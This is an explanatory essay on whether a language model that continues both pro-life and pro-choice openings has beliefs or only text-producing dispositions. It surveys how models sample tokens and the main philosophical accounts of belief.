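# Whether a language model that argues both sides of an issue has beliefs or only dispositions to produce text

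## The example, and how a language model continues a text

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. People often say that a chatbot thinks or believes something, just as they would about a person. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such remarks are literally true. A language model may hold some things to be true, or it may have only dispositions, which here means tendencies to produce certain text in certain circumstances.

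The 2022 blog post *Beliefs and Dispositions in Language Models and Ourselves* starts from a simple example. If GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, is given the opening of a pro-life argument, it continues the argument, and it does the same with a pro-choice opening. It seems natural to conclude that GPT has no belief about abortion. Since the release of GPT-2 in 2019, the post's author had been wondering whether humans have beliefs and reason with them, or are also just disposed to say different things in different situations.

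The answer to each question limits the answer to the other. A good debating coach can write fluently on both sides of an issue and still have beliefs, so such writing isn't enough to show that the writer believes nothing. Anyone who thinks that the coach has beliefs and GPT has none needs to identify some other difference between them. (The post favors the view that there is something very like belief here, partly because GPT-3 would continue a false passage about polar bears and would also label it false.) Looking for that difference requires some idea of what happens when a model continues a text.

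### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model works in tokens, which are units of text: usually a common word, or a fragment of a rarer one. Everything the model has to work from at a given moment, the prompt together with whatever it has already produced, is its context. From the context the network computes one probability for each token in its vocabulary:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n;\ \theta)$$

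Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens of the context, $x_{n+1}$ is the next token, and $\theta$ is the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network in current models.

The weights come from training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes how GPT-2, a network of 1.5 billion weights, was trained on the text of 8 million web pages solely to predict the next word from all the words before it. Such training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Ordinary use after training does not change the weights. A model with only this training is called a base model.

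To turn a list of probabilities into text, the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. At temperature 1 they keep those values. At 0.5 they become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent, and at 2 they become about 47, 33 and 19 percent. At temperature zero the software takes the most probable token every time.

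At a temperature above zero, any single output is one random draw from many possible ones, which matters when inferring something about the model from its text. *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation* (2024) therefore uses 500 independent responses to each prompt. When GPT had to finish a sentence about a woman having an abortion, it once described her as being in charge of her body. Human coders counted this as pro-abortion, but that one response is weak evidence about the other 499.

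### Two openings, one set of weights

Take two openings, made up for the purpose:

> Every abortion ends a human life. The law should therefore protect the

> Every pregnancy takes place in a woman's own body. The law should therefore protect the

The last six words are the same in both openings, so a program that used only those words would make the same prediction for each. GPT's network lets every earlier token affect the calculation, so the first sentence also affects the prediction. Tokens such as "unborn" or "child" would probably get much of the probability after the first opening, and "woman" or "right" after the second.

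If the software draws "unborn" in the first case and "woman" in the second, each word is added to its context and the network runs again. The first text is now slightly more pro-life than its opening, which makes further pro-life wording even more probable. The second text moves the other way in the same manner. After a few hundred tokens, the two texts have become essays with opposite conclusions. OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the text that comes before.

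In the notation above, $\theta$ is identical in the two runs and only $x_1$ to $x_n$ differ. The second run contains no trace of the first unless somebody pastes the first essay into its context. The 2022 post treats this as a real difference between its author and GPT. A person nearly always has a broad background that settles whether to say what they believe or make something up, whereas GPT has only the context it receives.

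The weights may still contain something about abortion. Any lasting tendencies the model has must be in the weights, since nothing else lasts, and the example shows only that an opening can outweigh them. When the opening doesn't steer the model toward a side, a lean may well appear. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) reports an early case, in which GPT-3 answered a questionnaire about moral values. When the prompt gave it a liberal or moderate affiliation, its answers came closest to those of liberal or moderate people. With no such prompt, they came closest to those of conservatives.

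A lean of this kind could be something like an opinion, or it could reflect which answers the model's training text makes most likely. Some evidence from base models fits the second reading. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. It measures how closely the probabilities each version gives to the possible answers match the spread of answers that people give. The base version came closer at every size tested, although the largest base model did hardly better than a uniform guess. On that evidence, a base model's response to an opinion question is more like a rough poll of the people who might be answering than one respondent's answer. The result doesn't rule out belief, but it means a model can give "yes" a 70 percent probability without being 70 percent confident that the answer is yes.

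### Asserting, supposing, acting a part, arguing on request

Suppose the first essay contains the sentence "A fetus has a right to life" (its denial, from the second essay, would work as well). People use a sentence like this in at least four ways.

They may assert it, that is, put it forward as true. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) lists stating, affirming and claiming as near synonyms of asserting. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes a common idea that a sincere assertion requires a speaker who believes the claim and intends to communicate it.

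A person may suppose a claim without believing it, as in "Say that a fetus has a right to life. Does it follow that the state may compel a woman to carry it?" Someone who reasons this way has to defend the reasoning but not the premise, and may well have chosen the premise in order to refute it.

When an actor speaks the sentence on stage, it belongs to the character, and the actor has done the job properly if the character would say it.

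Finally, a student may argue the pro-life side of a debate because her teacher assigned it to her. She plays no character and speaks in her own voice, but everybody in the room knows that the teacher chose the conclusion.

You can tell these apart by asking the speaker afterwards, "And do you think so?" The person who asserted the sentence can't answer "no" without taking something back or admitting to a lie, but the other three can. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, makes the same distinction in what it calls Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how the assistant should behave. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions but not performative ones, which both sides know don't directly express the speaker's own views. A persuasive essay or a role-play that the user asked for counts as performative. The document also lets Claude explain what a tarot card means without first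 disputing that tarot predicts anything, which is close to supposing.

The opening given to a base model usually doesn't settle which of the four is going on. "Every abortion ends a human life" might begin a sincere newspaper column, a debating handout, a speech by a character in a novel, or a paragraph that a philosopher is about to argue against. The model's probabilities for the next token reflect how likely each of these is, given the words so far. If the heading "Arguments for the motion" appears above the opening, the handout becomes the most likely. There was a fact about which of the four things each human author was doing, but the model gets from context to next token by the same kind of calculation in every case.

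*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out the case that language models don't assert anything, because assertion is intentional speech and they have no real intentions. The paper also considers the reply that their output might still work as a "quasi-assertion", from which a listener learns just as much. *Chatting with Bots* treats at least some chatbots as borderline cases that make "proto-assertions". Both papers discuss chatbots, and the case for assertion is presumably weaker for a base model, which addresses nobody.

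If asserting something requires believing it, we have to establish that a model has beliefs before we can establish that it asserts anything. Using its apparent assertions as the starting evidence for belief would therefore be circular. The two essays are also weak evidence that the model lacks beliefs, because it contradicts itself only if both essays are assertions. The student who argues pro-life on Monday and pro-choice on Tuesday doesn't contradict herself, and we can't tell from her two speeches whether she holds a view on abortion.

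### Why the example concerns a base model

Most people have never used a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token, and its behaviour can seem to miss the point. If asked for the capital of France, it is likely to continue with another question, such as one about the capital of Germany (Timoneda, 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*). Similarly, GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing further requests, about climate change or the big bang (Kahn, 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). Both continuations make sense if the text is a list of questions.

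Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, have the model write the Assistant's turns, and adjust the weights to make those turns more helpful and accurate. The model first learns to imitate example answers. Then, in the version Timoneda describes, human raters rank four to nine of its answers to the same prompt, and the developers train it to give more of the kind of answer the raters prefer.

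Post-training is much smaller than the first phase of training. For InstructGPT, an early post-trained version of GPT-3, it used less than 2 percent as much computation and data as the first phase, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). *Represented but misread* (2026) summarises an influential view that a model gets its knowledge from the first phase and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and a style.

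But the new weights do give different probabilities. The abortion example holds the weights fixed and varies the context, and *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a test that does the reverse. The model predicts what a user will type after tossing a coin, when one outcome leads to a harmless task and the other to a harmful one. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the two outcomes about equal probability. The post-trained version gives substantially more probability to whichever outcome leads to the harmless task, even though it is predicting the user's words.

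G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found another difference when they measured entropy, the spread of the next-token probabilities. For a post-trained Llama model with 70 billion weights, median entropy was 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, about the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens. On the model's own replies as an assistant, it was 0.02 nats, or almost no uncertainty. The base version showed no comparable drop on text the post-trained model had written.

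For these reasons, an assistant is a poor subject for the example in its original form. A pro-life opening pasted into a chat window reaches the assistant as a user's message, and the assistant may continue it, criticise it, or ask what the user wants done with it. If the user asks for a pro-life essay and then a pro-choice one, and the assistant writes both, it has argued on request, as Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to do for most viewpoints. The two essays are weak evidence about belief for the same reason that the student's two speeches are.

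A developer's decisions about political questions, including any training to stay neutral, affect how an assistant answers when asked directly for its view. In Timoneda's study, scripted users revealed their politics in small talk and then asked six current assistants about abortion. OpenAI's GPT took a position that matched each user's politics. Google's Gemma never took a position. Claude gave strongly conservative users an answer 35 percent of the time and almost never gave one to anyone else, while xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. A deployed assistant also has hidden instructions and filters around the model, and Timoneda points out that an outsider usually can't tell which of these layers produced a given answer.

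Even the 2022 post may not describe a pure base model. It identifies the model only as "GPT-3", and OpenAI had made InstructGPT the default for its customers that January, although Kahn reports that they could still choose the older GPT-3. The argument about context and weights doesn't depend on which model it was, but the post's outputs are less reliable as evidence about next-token training alone.

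To study plain continuation today, researchers take a model whose base version is public and give it bare text to continue. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gave base versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 openings such as "My job is to". *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) used a conversation without instructions that stops right after the next speaker's name. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (2024) is the closest to the abortion example. Its base models continued from a line announcing a social media post with a liberal or a conservative viewpoint, and the topics included the debate over fetal rights.

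## What it takes to have a belief

Philosophers use "belief" for something ordinary. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define it as the attitude we have when we regard something as true, and their examples range from 2 + 2 = 4 to the existence of God. We can believe something without thinking about it, so a woman who believes that abortion is wrong still believes it while she is asleep.

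While a person sleeps, her belief may consist only of what she would say, feel and conclude if the subject came up, much as salt in a dry jar is soluble because it would dissolve in water. If that is right, a belief is itself a pattern of dispositions, and "beliefs" and "only dispositions" aren't clear alternatives. As the debating coach shows, being disposed to finish an essay on either side isn't the same as having a belief about abortion. But a model might also be disposed to call abortion wrong whenever somebody asks, to rely on that claim when giving advice, and to object when others deny it. Dispositionalists, the philosophers who think of belief in this way, would have to ask whether those dispositions were broad and stable enough to count as a belief.

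Representationalists think that a believer must have the content of the belief stored inside it, in a form that affects its reasoning and behavior in the right way. Interpretationists think that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behavior attributes to it. To decide whether GPT has beliefs, representationalists would look for evidence in its internal states, while interpretationists would look at its behavior.

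### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, illustrates dispositionalism with the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Somebody who has this belief has behavioral dispositions: she tends to tell people about the beer, go to the fridge when she wants one, and offer one to a thirsty guest. She also has cognitive dispositions, which are tendencies to move from one mental state to another, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Finally, she has phenomenal dispositions, which are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences. If she opens the fridge and the beer is gone, she will feel surprised as well as look surprised.

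The dispositions we would associate with a belief are too many to list in full. Schwitzgebel calls the whole cluster the belief's stereotype, and on his account, people believe something when they match its stereotype closely enough. How closely they must match it depends partly on why we want to know. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even saying a sentence to oneself and feeling that it is true doesn't guarantee belief, because people sometimes do that with sentences they don't really understand.

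Someone can depart from the stereotype for a belief and still hold the belief. If Joe is too stingy to offer his guest a beer, or even to admit that he has any, we wouldn't conclude that he is unsure what is in his fridge. Joe has what Schwitzgebel calls an excuse. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can state a general rule for excuses, but excused departures tend to be limited to particular circumstances. Once the guest leaves, Joe again acts like someone who believes he has beer. Schwitzgebel notes in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* that an actor preparing a part has a similar excuse.

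For a dispositionalist, a student who argues the pro-choice side because her teacher assigned it can still believe that abortion is wrong, provided that outside the debate she talks, reasons and feels like someone who believes it. So a dispositionalist must look at the rest of GPT's behavior before counting its pro-choice essay as evidence against its believing that abortion is wrong. But a base model has no obvious equivalent of life outside the debate, since every text it writes continues some context.

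Some people only partly fit the stereotype for a belief. Schwitzgebel's example is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She criticizes a friend whose daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that her own son has any such problem. But when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and suspicious, and in certain moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Schwitzgebel thinks Geraldine is in between believing and not believing that her son smokes marijuana, and that once we know all her dispositions there is nothing further to find out. She is quite confident in some situations and equally confident of the opposite in others, which is different from being 60 percent sure.

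GPT's two essays look a little like this, because each is confident rather than undecided. But Geraldine's fear when her son comes home is a sign of what she suspects, and nobody prompted it by giving her a sentence to finish. Each of GPT's essays argues a side that somebody else chose, so neither is much evidence that GPT half-believes anything.

The best argument for dispositionalism starts from why we care what anyone believes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), an alien called Rudolfo becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we have no idea what is inside his head. Schwitzgebel adds that we care about a friend's beliefs because we care about what she would do, feel and infer. If her mind turned out to work quite differently from other people's, we might invent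 the word "schmelief" for what she has. But the useful word would be a third one, for what she and everyone else have in common.

An old objection to dispositionalism is that a belief produces no particular behavior by itself. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and thinks umbrellas work, so any list of the behavior that goes with a belief has to mention other beliefs and desires. Schwitzgebel accepts this because he isn't trying to define belief without mentioning other mental states. His account also includes phenomenal and cognitive dispositions, which are meant to cover people who keep their opinions to themselves. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) argue that his improvements to the older dispositionalism don't succeed. The objection that matters most for language models is that a list of dispositions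 doesn't explain why anyone has them.

### Belief as a stored content

Representationalists explain the dispositions by what the believer has stored. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then mentions it while watching a video about molluscs. Presumably something with that content stayed in Kai's memory, and the video brought it to mind. Philosophers call this a representation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Schwitzgebel's own estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of representationalism.

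To count as a belief, a representation has to play a particular role: the person draws conclusions from it, makes plans that depend on it and, in the right conditions, asserts it. Having the representation isn't enough, because a person who hopes, fears or imagines that abortion will become illegal represents the same content as a person who believes it.

To write a good pro-life essay, GPT must represent the content of pro-life claims in some form, and it presumably represents the content of pro-choice claims as well. A novelist likewise represents her villain's views in detail without having to share them. To show that GPT has beliefs, a representationalist needs to find a state that the network relies on as true, whoever it is writing as. We can't tell from the essays whether there is one.

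Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that stored representations can explain what psychologists know about belief better than dispositions, which can't explain it. They first argue that a disposition needs something to trigger it. A fragile glass breaks when something hits it, and a person disposed to say that abortion is wrong says so when some mental event sets off the disposition. The obvious candidate for that event is the activation of a representation, and a dispositionalist who accepts this has accepted most of representationalism.

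In a 1956 experiment with playing cards, people who had to pick out the spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. If beliefs have parts, somewhat as sentences do, this is easy to explain, because the second group's belief about what to pick out contains two extra negations. A dispositionalist can report that people with the two beliefs work at different speeds but can't easily explain why.

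Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also discuss a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Festinger and Carlsmith. People turned knobs, a very boring task, and the experimenters then asked them to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Some were paid $20 for this lie and others $1. The people who got $1 later said they had liked the task more than those who got $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is that the people who got $1 couldn't reconcile lying for so little money with the belief that they were good people, so they unconsciously came to believe that the task had been fun. Nothing in the stereotype for "that task was boring" would lead anyone to expect this.

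Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think a person can believe both a claim and its denial, because people store their beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another as long as nothing brings them together. For example, the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railroad ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. On this account, Geraldine believes both that her son smokes and that he doesn't, and the situation determines which belief she acts on.

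If GPT stored things in this way, it could believe that abortion is wrong and also believe that it isn't, and the opening would determine which belief it used. But the essays would look the same if GPT had only learned two ways of writing about abortion, so this proposal needs evidence from inside the network. (Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed criteria for when a model's internal state counts as representing a belief.)

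Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, replies that representationalists assume too much about the inner workings of minds. One problem he raises is that someone who believes there are eight planets seems also to believe there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than 127, yet it is hard to accept that she has stored each of these separately. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that experiments could settle which contents are stored, because recalling something usually takes less time than working it out. Their test would be hard to apply to a language model, which does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token.

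A theory of human belief may not fully apply to anything else. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum characterize believing partly by psychological laws, including a law that evidence against a belief makes the believer uncomfortable. Read strictly, this seems to mean that a system incapable of discomfort has no beliefs, whatever it stores. Schwitzgebel objects that an account of belief in general shouldn't rest on the details of human minds, and that even a skeptic about AI belief shouldn't rule it out on those grounds. A representationalist could probably drop the human details and still require stored content with the right role. This weaker version is also the one researchers could test by looking inside a network.

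They would still have to show that the state was about abortion. A familiar objection is that a system whose only inputs are text can't understand prompts about the external world. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, among others, have tried to answer it.

### Belief as what the best interpretation attributes

Interpretationists start from how we work out what other people believe. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of physics to predict a diver's path to the water. We take the design stance when we predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill because we know what the circulatory system is for. We take the intentional stance when we attribute beliefs and desires to someone and predict that she will act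 rationally on them. If a woman named Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions, her belief that a hurricane may be coming connects these actions in a way the other two stances would not reveal. For Dennett, having that belief is just fitting such a pattern.

Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. Using only the speaker's behavior and surroundings, the interpreter has to work out at the same time what the words mean and what the speaker believes. Davidson thought that a being has beliefs if an interpreter could in principle work out what it means and believes in this way.

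This account appeals to people who study language models because an outsider can test for a belief by attributing it to the model and checking the predictions that follow. The test doesn't require a theory of consciousness or of how the network stores information.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran this kind of test on nine models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game where players hide their roles, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. For each case, the model responded to 16 separate prompts, estimating a probability in some and making a decision, such as whether to accept a bet, in the others.

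The question was whether a single number could account for all 16 responses. For the yes-or-no decisions, the main formula was

$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z)}{1 - \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1 - z}$$

Here $z$, a number between 0 and 1, represents the model's degree of belief about the case, and $a_j = 1$ means that the model answered "yes" to prompt $j$. The formula turns both probabilities into odds and takes their logarithms. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ depend on the prompt but not on the case, and $\beta_j$ must be positive, so a stronger belief makes "yes" more likely. If a model treated each prompt as an unrelated piece of text, no value of $z$ would fit its responses well.

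Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which also tended to respond differently to equivalent decisions. These models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make the same choice when it was described in other terms.

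So the idea of belief helps predict what strong models do with questions like these. However, all the questions had factual answers, and the prompts asked for the model's judgment without assigning it a side. Even then, the models' answers depended partly on context. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason in writing about each case several times, giving a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning it had written.

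Critics of interpretationism object that it attributes beliefs too easily. *AI Wellbeing* notes that some versions might imply that a thermometer has beliefs and desires. Interpretationists can avoid this by requiring a system to meet background conditions as well as being interpretable. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program has beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that every viable form of interpretationism attributes beliefs to language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act. A base model that only continues a text does much less, so the conclusion may not apply to it.

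Dennett and Davidson both accept that two interpretations can fit the same behavior equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. GPT's essays are an extreme case. One interpreter could decide that GPT thinks abortion is wrong and wrote the pro-choice essay as an exercise. Another could decide the opposite, and both interpretations would fit the essays. A third interpreter, who credits GPT with no view on abortion and relies only on the opening, would predict the essays at least as well as the other two while assuming less. If the essays were the only evidence, an interpretationist should side with the third.

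### Belief* and its four conditions

Schwitzgebel thinks that conscious experience is part of what we care about when we ask what someone believes, so on his account something with no experiences could at best be an in-between believer. He expects the dispute about whether AI systems are conscious to last a long time. Meanwhile people will want to talk about what a model "thinks" or "knows", and for this purpose he introduces belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model might have the belief* that P if it meets four conditions:

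1. When someone asks it directly about P, it consistently answers with P or something to the same effect.
2. It frequently produces P when P is relevant to something else it is writing, for example when P supports an answer to another question.
3. It rarely denies P, or writes what would read as a claim of ignorance about P if a person had written it. The same goes for anything that follows straightforwardly from P and its other beliefs*.
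4. When P and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply some further claim Q, and the truth of Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly produces Q or enters a state that makes it easier to produce Q later.

Schwitzgebel adds that these dispositions should be fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against P. He deliberately leaves the conditions vague and recommends asking only whether a model meets them well enough for the purpose at hand.

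"Paris is the capital of France" is an easy case. GPT-4 already contradicted a user who suggested that the capital was Nice, and it relied on the right answer when recommending places for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. Schwitzgebel thinks that behavior of this sort is probably enough for belief*. He contrasts it with two failures from early 2025. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes eggs to waffles. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt. (Cobalt is correct, and newer models would probably do better.)

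Testing whether a base model believes that Paris is the capital of France takes some care. The model may continue a bare question with more questions, so the question has to come in a form that makes an answer likely, such as a completed quiz. A base model will also write that the capital is Nice if the opening suggests a list of common mistakes. Such denials presumably don't count against the belief, just as an actor's lines don't count against what the actor believes. This is plausible because the model makes them only in contexts of that kind and writes "Paris" elsewhere.

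Within the pro-life essay, GPT treats "abortion is wrong" as the conditions about relevance and inference require. It repeats the claim, uses it as a premise, and concludes that the law should protect the unborn child. But in the pro-choice essay it repeatedly denies the claim, even though only the opening has changed and the new opening gives no new evidence about abortion. If those denials count, GPT doesn't have the belief* that abortion is wrong. By the same reasoning, it doesn't have the belief* that abortion is permissible.

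The denials may not count, because the opening could give GPT the same excuse the student has. We would then have to see what GPT writes when nothing in the context favors a side, which the example doesn't show. A model that answered "yes, it is wrong" 70 percent of the time and "no" otherwise would hardly be consistent, and an assistant that always declined to answer would fail the condition on direct questions too. *Emulate or Estimate?* suggests that a base model's answers about abortion roughly follow the spread of human opinion. If so, those answers will vary because people disagree about abortion, whereas nearly everyone who writes about the capital of France agrees on what it is.

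### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief that P if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes P. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term. People who think that language models can't really believe anything can therefore still agree that the models have quasi-beliefs. A programmer can ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux without settling what belief is.

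Quasi-beliefs are cheap, as Chalmers admits. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map can quasi-believe that the apartment occupies a certain space. But an opponent might say that language models behave too erratically to have even these. Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to get started, and that a model can have many quasi-beliefs while having none in areas where its behavior is too inconsistent. This seems right about Paris, but it doesn't settle the abortion case. GPT could quasi-believe a great deal about French geography, and about how pro-life writers argue, without quasi-believing anything about whether those writers are right. (Chalmers also ties the quasi-believer to a single conversation, which would make the two essays the work of two quasi-believers.)

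Some critics object that the term "quasi-belief" hides how differently language models behave from people. It suggests a state that is roughly a belief and will remain so in new situations, but a model's behavior might look human in familiar contexts and bizarre in others. The critics compare this to calling rationalization "quasi-rationality", when rationalization only imitates reasoning. They would rather describe which of the usual consequences of a belief a model shows in each context and which are missing. Others add that if a single prompt can reverse a quasi-belief, it would be more accurate to call it a context-dependent prediction.

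These objections don't refute Chalmers's definition, because it includes no claim about new contexts, and he can deny that a state so easily reversed is a quasi-belief at all. But people will probably use the word more loosely than he does. When a woman tells us that abortion is wrong, we can guess how she might vote and which arguments will annoy her, because these things tend to go together in people. A pro-life essay from GPT gives us no such basis for guessing what it will write tomorrow.

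### What each account would need to know about GPT

A dispositionalist would need far more of GPT's output than two essays. They would need its answers to direct questions about abortion when no side is assigned, and its texts on other subjects where a view about abortion might show, such as a summary of a hospital's duties or a story in which a character decides whether to feel guilty. If GPT generally leaned to one side, they would then check whether it departs from that side only when the context calls for it. Before calling GPT a full believer, Schwitzgebel would also need to know whether it has conscious experiences.

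A representationalist would have to look inside the network while it writes both essays. They would look for a state that has the content that abortion is wrong, persists when the opening changes, and affects what GPT concludes. This state must also be separate from any state that represents only that the current writer thinks abortion is wrong. If researchers found only the state about the writer, that would show that GPT represents other people's views on abortion, but it would not be evidence that GPT has a view of its own.

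An interpretationist could decide whether GPT has a belief about abortion by comparing two ways of predicting how it will continue new texts. The first uses only the opening of each text. The second also assumes that GPT thinks abortion is wrong (or that it isn't). If the assumption doesn't improve the predictions, even for openings that favor neither side, there is no reason to attribute the belief. Smolin and Wilder's method could probably be used for this. Its main test compares a model's responses with one another, so it could work even though people disagree about whether abortion is wrong.

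## The view that the model only continues text

On the continuation view, GPT has no opinion about abortion, whether it is writing a pro-life essay or a pro-choice one. It identifies the kind of text from the opening and writes more of it. People who hold this view have to explain how a model with no opinion can argue so fluently for either side, and why that explanation rules out the model having beliefs.

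### Guessing who is writing

One good way to predict how a text will go on is to guess who wrote it. Suppose the possible authors fall into types, such as pro-life columnists, pro-choice columnists and people writing jokes. The probability of the next token is then

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_{a} P(x \mid a, c)\, P(a \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the context, $x$ is a possible next token, and $a$ runs over the types of author. $P(a \mid c)$ is the probability that an author of type $a$ wrote the context, and $P(x \mid a, c)$ is the probability that such an author would write $x$ next. The formula averages what the different authors would write, and gives more weight to the authors who are more likely to be the one writing. The weights come from Bayes's rule:

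$$P(a \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid a)\, P(a)}{\sum_{b} P(c \mid b)\, P(b)}$$

An invented example shows how quickly text can indicate its author's position. Suppose half of all authors are pro-life and half are pro-choice, and a pro-life author is nine times as likely as a pro-choice one to open with "Every abortion ends a human life." The odds that the author is pro-life start at 1 to 1 and rise to 9 to 1 after that opening, a probability of 0.90. If a second sentence is also nine times as likely to come from a pro-life author, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or a probability of about 0.99.

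Suppose that after "The law should therefore protect the", a pro-life author would write "unborn" 60 percent of the time and a pro-choice author 2 percent of the time. A predictor with no information about the author would give "unborn" a probability of 31 percent. That probability would rise to about 54 percent after one pro-life sentence and about 59 percent after two. The calculation never uses a probability that abortion is wrong.

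The same reasoning applies to false openings. In *Beliefs and Dispositions in Language Models and Ourselves*, one passage opens with the claim that polar bears live only on tropical islands like Hawaii, and GPT-3 continued it by adding that they enjoy eating coconuts and that their scientific name is *Ursus tropicalis*. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that jokers make up 0.1 percent of authors but are 10,000 times more likely than other authors to write such an opening. The opening then raises the odds that its author is a joker from 1:999 to 10,000:999, a probability of about 0.91. Since jokers tend to keep joking, the best prediction is that more false claims will follow.

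But the passage is strong evidence of a joking writer only because serious writers don't say such things about polar bears. A predictor that had learned nothing about where polar bears live, or at least about where serious writers say they live, couldn't recognize the joke. So even on the continuation view, the model must have absorbed a good deal of information, though it believes none of it.

A reader commenting under the post gives the continuation view's answer to why GPT-3 would also label the passage false. The reader argues that "false" is statistically the likelier remark about such a passage, and that GPT has no experience of the world from which it could learn what the word means. The formula is consistent with the first claim, because putting the passage in quotation marks and following it with "The passage above is" changes the likely author from a joker to someone commenting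 on a joke.

The formula describes what an ideal predictor could do, and the network needn't contain a list of authors or apply Bayes's rule. If we can choose the types of author freely, we can write any predictor's probabilities in this form, including those of a predictor with beliefs. The formula alone therefore can't show that a model has no beliefs.

Some evidence suggests that models behave a little like this. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes 2021 work by Xie and colleagues on prompts that contain a few examples of a task. Xie and colleagues supposed that a hidden concept explains the examples, worked out how a perfect Bayesian would guess it, and compared this with GPT-2. GPT-2 learned quickly, as the Bayesian did, and kept improving with more examples. Inferring a hidden concept has the same form as inferring an author, although a concept isn't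 an author.

### Shanahan's bare language model

The best-known case against saying that a base model has beliefs is Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Shanahan separates the "bare-bones" model, which only computes probabilities for the next token, from the chatbot or other system that engineers build around it. He thinks that when we give the bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing, not who walked on the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer because those words are likely to come next.

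A language model can complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo went after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire". Readers know that the first answer is about the real Moon, the second about the wording of a rhyme and the third about a novel. On this view, the bare model is predicting likely next words in all three cases.

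Shanahan concludes that knowing Burundi is south of Rwanda is different from knowing that the word "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is". If they were the same, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would mean knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

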